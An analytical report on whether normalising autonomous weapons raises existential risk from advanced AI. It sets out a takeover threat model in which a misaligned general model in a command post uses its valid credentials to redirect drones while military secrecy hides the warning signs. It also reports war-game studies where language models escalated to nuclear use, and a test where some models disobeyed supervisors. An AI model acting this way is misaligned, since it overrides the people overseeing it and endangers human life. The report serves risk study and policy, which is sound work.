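# Autonomous Kill Chains and Existential Risk from Advanced AI

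## What a kill chain is and what the question asks

A kill chain is the series of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. People once carried out almost all of these steps, but software now does a growing share of the work, and some weapons can go from search to attack without anyone approving the strike. Separately, many people in AI research argue that future systems, far more capable than today's, could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. This report asks whether that catastrophe becomes more likely if armed forces and governments get used to machines that kill without a person's decision.

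### The six steps

The military usually lists the steps of a kill chain as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American airmen have used this list since the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what happens at each step when an unplanned target appears. The whole chain can be quick even with people involved at every step. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the example of a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein there at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater.

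As a simpler, invented example, suppose an army is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has been shelling a town from somewhere in a forest.

To *find* a launcher, a commander first has to decide that launchers matter and where to look. Analysts then watch drone video until one of them notices a shape among the trees that might be a launcher. Image-recognition software can also pick out possible launchers, and can cover more screens than a team of analysts could, but a person still chooses what it looks for.

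In the *fix* step, staff determine whether the shape is a launcher or a timber lorry, and exactly where it is. They point more sensors at it, compare the results and estimate how long it will stay put. A machine can merge the sensor data and return a label with coordinates. When the truck drives off, somebody has to *track* it. An operator keeps a camera on it, and if it vanishes under a bridge, the staff go back to the fix step or start again. Software can also do the tracking. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that dives onto its target and explodes, could keep chasing a target that a person had chosen even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

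Most of the human judgment happens in the step confusingly called *target*. Officers decide what the strike should achieve, pick a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of places they may not hit, and then get approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this step can take longer than any other. Software can propose the weapon and estimate the blast. An autonomous weapon goes further and removes approval of the particular target. Before launch, someone loads a description of what to attack, and the weapon can attack anything that fits it.

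To *engage*, a controller confirms that the truck is hostile and orders the weapon's operator to fire, and the operator has to receive and understand the order. An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a stored description. Analysts then *assess* the wreck and say whether to strike again. Software can also do this by comparing pictures from before and after the attack. If its result goes straight back into the search, the chain becomes a loop that runs without a person.

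In practice, some steps run in parallel. When the aircraft that spots the truck also carries missiles, find and fix can happen almost at once and approval can be quick. Commanders may also delegate the authority to attack to whichever command post has the best information. The pressure for speed existed before autonomous systems, and Air Force doctrine includes a warning that speeding up the decision adds risk because staff have less time to coordinate.

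### Four kinds of system

Talk of "killer robots" tends to run together several things that differ in who, or what, picks the target.

A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but the person at the controls may still make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish news site Anews points out. In that case, the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, sometimes with a single click. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes the US Army's ATLAS programme, which aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could manually. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" without classifying them as hostile or not. The operator formally decides, but Schwarz argues that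 the human role still shrinks because the software has already narrowed the choice and set the pace by the time the operator looks.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is essentially the Pentagon's definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It includes weapons that a supervisor can override, and it doesn't require AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition.

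People often classify these weapons by the human's role in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) adds "human out of the loop" for weapons that need no further human intervention. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says it is a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment covers how, when and where to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to steer it.

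The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is unclear. The Pentagon still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous, its rough equivalent of having a human in the loop, if the operator has selected a specific group of targets instead of a single one. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter to hide before it arrives. If the drones then search the area for them one by one, it is hard to say whether a person chose the tanks they destroy.

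A general model that directs several weapons is the hardest case to classify. A general model is a large AI model, like those behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task, whereas the software in a Harpy does one. Such a model could be installed in a command post to read the reports, make a plan and send orders to twenty drones, and each drone could be an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft with a machine as its pilot. The company Scale AI promotes something in this direction as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and execute multi-step actions, though it presents them as teammates for human commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories, which describe single weapon systems.

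The general model deserves most of the attention in assessing existential risk because it can form plans, whereas a Harpy can only look for radar signals. If the general model has the wrong aims, the weapons it directs will serve those aims too.

### Misalignment, takeover and catastrophe

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This wider definition covers a rebellious AI, as the usual one does, but also a war that automated systems escalate faster than governments can follow.

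A takeover goes beyond either because an AI system, or several together, takes lasting power from humanity against its will. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover could be one, but so could a war from which civilisation never recovered or a permanent tyranny, neither of which requires a misaligned AI.

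Embodied AI acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or drones. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes footage from the company Foundation of its humanlike Phantom robot gingerly loading a mortar. A drone that recognises targets with onboard AI is also embodied. A chatbot is embodied only if someone connects it to a machine that moves.

### What normalisation consists of

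Normalisation is the process by which autonomous killing becomes lawful in practice, routine in institutions and built into equipment. These three changes can happen at different speeds or move in opposite directions.

Law and policy allow autonomous weapons by default. The existing law of war applies to them, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Anews reports that a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of expert talks, although many states had wanted immediate negotiations on binding rules. The United States does not prohibit the weapons, but a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review them before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum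 whose stated aim was to accelerate military AI responsibly.

Institutional habit depends on what staff train for and what they stop questioning. On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon rarely creates new commands; the last was Space Command, in 2019. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for firming up the command. A dedicated command gives autonomous warfare a budget and a career path, which tend to last whatever the rules on human approval are. An opinion piece in Firstpost describes what might follow, with "in the loop" turning into "on the loop"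 in procurement documents and emergency exceptions becoming routine. The piece offers no measurements to support this forecast, but it seems plausible.

Equipment that armed forces have already bought and connected also matters. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The limit on the drone's autonomy is partly a setting and a procedure. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes the remaining step, to AI that finds the target on its own, as mainly a software challenge. A government can change a rule or software quickly, but stockpiles, factories and data links take much longer to build, and they remain after the policy is reversed.

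So a state could forbid any attack without human approval and still assemble everything needed for one, or permit such attacks and buy none of the equipment. The distinction matters because the routes to catastrophe depend on different parts. An AI system that sought to use force would need the equipment and its connections, and the text of a treaty would not stop it. If the danger is that people grow careless about AI in general, habit matters more.

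### A difference between two risks

The question is then about a difference between two conditional risks, that is, between the probability of catastrophe in two stated circumstances:

added risk = P(catastrophe | normalisation) − P(catastrophe | no normalisation)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI were 6 per cent in a world that normalises autonomous killing and 5 per cent in a world that does not. These figures are invented, but with them the added risk would be one percentage point. If both figures were 6 per cent, the added risk would be zero, however frightening the weapons were. It could also be negative if armed forces that handle autonomous weapons learned early how to keep AI systems in check.

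The two worlds must be alike in other respects, or the comparison will be misleading. A government that feels threatened has reason both to adopt autonomous weapons and to rush AI development. Simply comparing a world where governments feel threatened with one where they don't would therefore attribute effects of the rivalry to the weapons. The relevant change is the one that normalisation itself causes, including any worsening of the rivalry.

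Most of the public argument about these weapons concerns the law of war rather than existential risk. The law obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that these duties are difficult to meet with weapons whose effects are hard to predict. If the machine that hunts the rocket launcher hits the timber lorry and kills the driver, that is a grave wrong, possibly a crime, and perhaps nobody will be held responsible. But the munition has destroyed itself, its software could only match shapes, and the mistake has brought no AI system closer to power over anyone. Unless the strike sets off something larger, it does not add to existential risk.

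The same reasoning applies to the weapons' supposed benefits. The US government has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and spare civilians. It may be right, but that would not change the chance of human extinction. An arsenal that always hit its targets could be more dangerous than a less accurate one if a misaligned model came to command it, because it would carry out bad orders as reliably as good ones.

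Today's weapons could add to the risk even though they are crude. An AI system that attempted a takeover would encounter the armed forces of its time, which depend on what governments build, connect and get used to beforehand. A clumsy drone from 2026 may matter little in itself, but the data link it uses, the command that owns it and the loose approval rule introduced with it could all remain when a much better drone replaces it.

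How much that matters depends on how easily a capable AI could take over without gaining control of a military. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for existential risk relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by many different paths. If that assumption is right, one more path hardly changes the odds. If it is wrong, there is a range of AI capability in which a takeover attempt might fail for lack of force, and in that range a ready supply of machines that kill on command could decide the outcome.

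## The case that armed machines would give a misaligned AI the force it lacks

Some AI safety researchers think that this range of capability exists and that armed forces are widening it by giving AI systems the weapons a takeover would need. Their argument builds on a more general one about why an AI would seek power.

### Where force enters the argument about power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the general argument in six premises. By 2070, people will be able to build and afford AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some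 deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's first premise concerns tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, politics or war. An AI could gain power through most of these tasks without using weapons. It could get rich, invent something, or talk people into helping it. Even military strategy is a kind of planning, and somebody has to carry out the plan.

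Being smarter than humans may not be enough either. People sometimes argue that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, not stronger. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight", and adds that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors are groups with technology. By analogy, an AI would need equipment, or people with equipment, to turn good plans into physical results.

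Physical force matters to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that scattered power-seeking grows into the defeat of humanity, because people will resist. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The AI would work against the people trying to stop it, and those people have police forces and armies. They can cut the power to a data centre or, in the worst case, bomb it. An AI that has neither deceived these people nor won them over would have to be able to defeat them.

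Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the overall risk is the product of the six. If access to weapons made the fifth premise 1.5 times as likely and did not change the others, his original estimate of 5 per cent would become 7.5 per cent. The factor of 1.5 is invented, and most of the disagreement is about what the real figure would be.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) lists three ways an AI could get enough force to take over. It could take control of weapons that armed forces already have, build its own, or get militaries to stand down through persuasion, threats or control of something like the American nuclear arsenal. Steckler, who has commanded a company in the US military, thinks all three are unlikely. The argument in this section is mostly about the first. Armies that have normalised autonomous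 killing would own more weapons that don't need a person to fire them, so a takeover would need fewer human accomplices.

### From military integration to takeover

Khursheed and Turner make the argument in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, posted in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Steckler treats the post as a summary of a view common in the field. The argument has five steps: armed forces are integrating AI in haste; a misaligned AI would normally have to acquire physical force for itself; integration gives it that force; a takeover therefore requires less capability; and the warning signs may stay classified.

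There is decent evidence that armed forces are adopting AI targeting hastily. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the US military used a targeting system running Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, to generate and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that armed forces can update autonomous targeting through software and spread it across units faster than American doctrine or formal rules can adapt. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes the Biden administration's rules on AI risk as already inadequate and likely to be weakened further under Donald Trump.

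However, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* points out that the White House told the Pentagon both to update its weapons directive and to preserve the chain of command. There is also better evidence that the Pentagon intends to move quickly than that it will. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) lists eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon is calling for, including cultural inertia, bureaucracy and testing requirements.

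Steckler, a sceptic, provides some of the best support for the claim that an AI would normally have to win control of armed force. He notes that American military equipment is generally physically guarded, kept off the internet and controlled by people. As a company commander, he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He judges that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Steckler offers this as a reason not to expect a takeover. Khursheed and Turner can accept his account of these safeguards, since their concern is that armed forces will remove them themselves.

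The invented command post, where a general model directs twenty drones, shows how integration would do that. A misaligned AI outside the command post would have to break into the drones' data link, work out the command format, send orders that look genuine, and keep the operators from noticing until it was too late. It would probably have to do this separately for each type of drone. The model inside already has valid credentials, the drones accept its orders, and the staff expect it to send them. If it were misaligned, it would only have to change the orders. If other command posts run copies of the same model, the copies may well share its misaligned aim.

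A similar concern applies outside the military. RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that millions of widely sold robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If the robots were armed, the AI would gain their weapons too. RAND also expects robots' benefits to outweigh their risks in most contexts, and thinks existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly.

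Cotra, an AI safety researcher whom Steckler quotes, describes a later and larger handover. In her account, AI agents first come to run an AI company and the development of later AI systems. By that point governments and militaries may depend entirely on those systems, which makes it possible for the AI to seize "hard power". Weapons are the last stage of this takeover, so limits on autonomous weapons could at best interrupt it near the end.

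The fourth step concerns the capability threshold, the lowest level of AI capability at which a takeover attempt would succeed. Call it T₀ when the AI has no military access and T₁ when it does. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, let T₀ be 80 and T₁ be 60. An AI at 90 would win in either case and an AI at 50 would lose in either case. The weapons decide the outcome only for an AI between 60 and 80. If misaligned AIs would make the same attempts in both worlds, then:

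added risk of takeover = P(the most capable attempt falls between T₁ and T₀)

But they might not make the same attempts. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI that can't take over easily faces trade-offs in deciding whether to try. An AI at 70 with no access to weapons would expect to lose, so it has a reason to keep cooperating or to wait until it is stronger. If it commanded an army's drones, it would no longer have that reason. Weapons could therefore make an attempt more likely as well as more likely to succeed, which would raise the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise along with his fifth.

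The argument could be weaker if the AI at 70 would otherwise have waited until it reached 80, because the weapons would then only bring the takeover forward. How much this matters depends on what people would have done with the extra time. If they would have noticed and corrected the misalignment, losing that time could be fatal.

Military secrecy could prevent an AI's misbehaviour from serving as a "warning shot". In AI governance, a warning shot is an event that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence of the danger, often by causing harm well short of extinction. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* analyses how likely one is to succeed, which requires that people find out about it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Cotra could investigate and publish a blog post about the attack. If a model departed from its orders inside a military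 network, the evidence would be in classified logs. The officers who read them might mistake the behaviour for a bug, and many of the researchers best able to recognise misalignment would never see the logs.

One recent case suggests how little outsiders might learn. Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon to say whether it used AI systems in a deadly strike on an Iranian school in the opening hours of the war, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare*. If legislators have to ask whether AI played any part in such a widely known strike, they are unlikely to hear that a sergeant cancelled odd orders from a model. The case concerns a possible mistake, not misalignment. An armed force can act on a warning that it keeps secret, but AI companies, other governments and the public can't.

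### What war would add

Khursheed and Turner's argument begins with haste, and war is an obvious cause of haste. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not fought directly between great powers. One of their three hypotheses is that such conflicts increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI. They propose that war does this by making armed forces more likely to deploy misaligned systems, giving those systems riskier affordances (permissions, connections or tools that let an AI act), and making problems harder to detect and contain.

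War makes hasty deployment more tempting because time and resources are short. If making a system safe also makes it slower, less capable or less autonomous, a government at war may settle for less safety. Kempkey and colleagues call this plausible but "highly conditional". It depends on how much safety measures would reduce the performance of future models, and on whether that loss would outweigh armed forces' preference for reliable systems.

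In a fragile state after years of fighting, many experienced officers and officials may be dead or abroad, and AI can fill their places in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system would then have more information, power and autonomy with which to pursue its own aims. This can happen without anyone deciding that the AI should run the war, because using it to fill each vacancy looks like a sensible stopgap. But Kempkey and colleagues think the effect could be much smaller, or even reversed, if the AI assists people without replacing them and people remain able to intervene.

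Detection gets harder partly because governments may deploy early, hoping for a decisive advantage, and then find the deployment difficult to undo. Different AI systems and human units also affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. If a militia's drones hit a convoy nobody told them to attack, the cause could be enemy jamming, a forged message, an old map or a misaligned planning model. The militia would have to notice that something was wrong, find which system caused it, and step in, perhaps by switching off a model its defences depend on. Kempkey and colleagues consider these mechanisms the most speculative of all, and note that AI monitoring and open-source intelligence might make such failures easier to see.

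Kempkey and colleagues also describe the whole hypothesis as the most speculative of their three. They break the risk down into factors and assess each one for great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, but decline to do so for loss of control because they say it would give false precision. They present the loss-of-control hypothesis as a priority for further work "rather than a settled finding". All of it depends on smaller states and armed groups getting AI capable enough to pose a real risk of loss of control. That could happen through an arms race, or because companies release the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, but they don't forecast when.

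In their account the cause is war, so the argument needs another step to apply to normalisation. The step would be that a state which has always required a person to approve each attack would have to break its own rule and build new connections during a war, whereas a state used to autonomous killing could put a more capable model into a system that already works. This seems right to me only where the existing system was built to take orders from a general model. An army with ten thousand Harpy-like drones, for example, would still have to build most of what a misaligned planner would need.

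### The argument as premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Armed forces are giving general models access to weapons, or to the systems that command them, faster than they can establish that the models are reliable. (Empirical, and observable today.)
2. Normalising autonomous killing leads to more of this access than there would otherwise be. (Empirical, but it needs a comparison with a world that nobody can observe.)
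3. At least one model with such access will be misaligned, and power over people will serve its aims. (Partly empirical. Tests on current models bear on it, but it is a forecast about later ones.)
4. Without such access, a misaligned AI would find physical force hard to get. (Empirical, though the answer changes with the AI's capability.)
5. With it, the AI could turn the weapons on people who resist, and they could not cut the connection in time. (Empirical, and mostly a matter of engineering.)
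6. The capability threshold for a takeover is therefore lower. (Follows from premises 4 and 5.)
7. Some misaligned AI will attempt a takeover while its capability lies between the lower threshold and the higher one. (Empirical, a forecast.)
8. People will not see and act on the warning signs before then. (Empirical. Secrecy makes it more likely.)
9. So normalisation raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. (The conclusion, provided that a takeover would be one.)

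Evidence could in principle overturn any step of the argument except the purely philosophical judgment that a takeover would count as a catastrophe. The argument requires an AI to command enough force, in the right places, to defeat the people who would otherwise shut it down. That is much more than a single rogue drone unit, though it doesn't require every army to hand over its weapons.

### Would commanders accept an unpredictable AI?

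An officer whose own soldiers are near the target has strong reason to refuse a weapon that might attack them. If commanders insist on predictable systems, misaligned models would probably rarely be used in weapons. The first premise would then fail in wartime, when it would be most dangerous if true.

Militaries do prefer predictable weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's weapons directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He said these often used essentially deterministic software, which responds to the same input in the same way every time. The Record reports that military planners worry about manipulation and unintended behaviour in newer AI. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the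 US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, wants officials to test and accredit each model for specific uses instead of declaring it safe in general.

But commanders can only judge systems by the behaviour they have seen. Carlsmith's third premise already assumes that misaligned systems will look attractive to deploy. Test results would be the same whether a model follows every order because it has the right aims or because following orders suits its aims for now. Ordinary malfunctions are also hard to screen out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that machine-learning models can fail unpredictably and without warning in conditions unlike their training. It adds that autonomy is most useful where communications fail or decisions must be fast, which is also where no person is in a position to catch the failure. Such a malfunction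 is very different from a takeover attempt, but it shows that commanders can want predictable systems and still not get them.

Commanders also want speed and low cost. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that armed forces become more lethal when they develop weapons to be cheap and quick to deploy than when they develop them to meet compliance measures. Its evidence comes from records of roughly 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet, a drone that dives onto its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. The paper also criticises American procurement for favouring accuracy and reliability. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because the approach the paper recommends includes proving weapons in battle, which tests whether they work, and because a Lancet that misses is a much smaller problem than a planning model that disobeys.

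Some governments may have a further reason to accept the risk. War Room (2024) argues that totalitarian regimes fear their own soldiers might turn on them, and that autonomous systems make these regimes less dependent on those soldiers. Such a ruler would compare an AI's reliability with his generals', and might prefer the AI even if he had doubts about it.

The objection is weakest at the command post. The former AI chief who wants specialised, accredited tools also allows that general models might be suitable for "orchestrating workflow", or deciding which tool does what and when. An army could follow his advice, buy twenty thoroughly tested drones that carry out orders exactly, and let a general model issue the orders. The drones' predictability would then help a misaligned model. So the preference for predictable weapons is a good reason to expect simple software inside the munition,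 but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep general models out of command. To prevent a general model from directing the weapons, an armed force would have to deny it authority to issue attack orders, or check each order by some means that the model cannot influence.

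## The case that the danger comes through war and through people who seize power

Khursheed and Turner's argument depends on an AI turning against the people who use it. Two other routes to catastrophe would exist even if every AI system did exactly what its owners built it to do. The automated forces of hostile states could pull them into a war that nobody chose, or a few people could use an army of machines to take over a country and perhaps then the rest of the world.

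### Fights too fast for people to stop

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025, he described to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez how the danger could come through war. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle. Scharre expects this small area of machine-run combat to grow over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side find and attack targets along a whole front. Commanders could still give general directions, like a coach on the sidelines, but they couldn't intervene in real time.

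Armed forces could give up human control without wanting to. Scharre says that senior American officers mostly want people to stay in control. But if one side reacts faster, the other has a reason to speed up as well, even if its decisions get worse.

A fight between autonomous weapons might escalate before any human could intervene. Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Both have programmed their drones to return fire, call in others nearby and attack whatever launched a weapon at them, all rules that a sensible officer might approve. One drone mistakes a fishing boat's flare for a missile and shoots down a nearby enemy drone. The other side's drones fire back and call for help, and then the batteries on shore join in. If each exchange takes five seconds and the duty officers need three minutes to work out what is going on, there will be 36 exchanges before anyone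 gives an order.

Something similar already happens in stock markets, where trading programs that react to each other in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges now use "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too violently. Scharre worries about a "flash war" with no equivalent way to pause the fighting. An exchange has authority over all its traders, but nobody has that authority over two armies, and whichever side stops first may lose its drones.

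Better testing would be of limited help, because a weapon should be predictable to its owner but unpredictable to its enemy. If the drones in the strait always attack the source of a certain radar signal, the enemy can make them attack a neutral ship by putting a transmitter on it. The owner can prevent this by letting the drones vary their behaviour more, but then the owner's staff are also less able to predict what the drones will do.

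Secrecy is a partial solution. An owner who keeps the drones' rules secret can predict what the drones will do while the enemy can't, at least if the software is simple. But what happens in the strait depends on both sides' rules, and neither side can test its drones against rules the other is hiding. Even if each side's drones pass all their tests, the two sides' drones could still fight in ways that those tests didn't cover.

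This mechanism is plausible, but there is little experience to check it against, and the main evidence for it is still an analogy with finance. Scharre notes that armed forces have rarely used the automatic defence modes in war, although Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces in a couple of incidents in 2003. Most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled when he spoke. He sees arguments both ways on whether AI makes war more likely. Better surveillance could prevent some wars by making surprise attacks harder to prepare. But governments can't compare swarm software as easily as they can count tanks, so both sides may expect to win.

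### Language models in war games

Unlike the drones in the strait, general models don't follow fixed rules. Several researchers have tested how these models act when they play national leaders in a simulated crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 days, the nations chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. The four models with safety training used nuclear weapons in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, used them in about 7 per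 cent of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then both simultaneously announced an action and privately chose the one they would take, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

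At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When a player made a nuclear move, including a threat, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something or surrendering, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that Payne had added to imitate accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes limited to military targets in the disputed territory, but it had already escalated so far that one such accident turned the strikes into all-out war. This is close to what Scharre fears, except that it happened over turns instead of seconds.

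GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a time limit. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, an army that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have greatly overestimated its caution.

A larger and more recent test found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened to use them more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an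 American think tank, and from Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare".

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked one multiple-choice question at a time, while Payne's models had an opponent who might retaliate, a history of broken promises and something to lose. Low rates of nuclear use in single answers are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do on the twentieth turn of a crisis. Payne's games were artificial too, with invented states and a winner at the end, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory.

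The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that the gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily bias.

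It's harder to say whether the models are more warlike than people, because neither study had human players face the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do mention an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that the alarm is premature because users can do a lot to reduce escalation themselves. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its output less random reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

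Those very simple changes had large effects, which shows that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and even the versions that escalated least still escalated somewhat. Users can also make models escalate more. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. A government at war may well describe its situation in those terms.

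The language used may also affect whether a model recommends nuclear strikes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and asks whether associations in another language could make models more restrained. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

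*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. This result is closer to the takeover argument. In a war, a model could cause a disaster without disobeying anyone, by giving bad advice to people who trust it.

None of these experiments tested a drone, so they matter here only if getting used to autonomous weapons also makes armed forces more willing to take strategic advice from a general-purpose model or let it decide.

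### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. If governments keep these promises, no AI will launch a nuclear missile by itself, but software could still warn the person in charge of an incoming attack.

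In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He correctly suspected a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place.

Nobody has good data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but if a system estimates a 70 per cent chance of nuclear attack, they can't check that estimate against a record of real attacks. The system may explain its estimate, but the explanation may not reflect how the system produced it. The Soviet Union had a computer system, VRYAN, that was meant to predict an American attack from signs such as how much blood the United States was storing. According to Scharre, its data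 were worthless because the KGB rewarded officers for sending in reports whether or not the reports meant anything.

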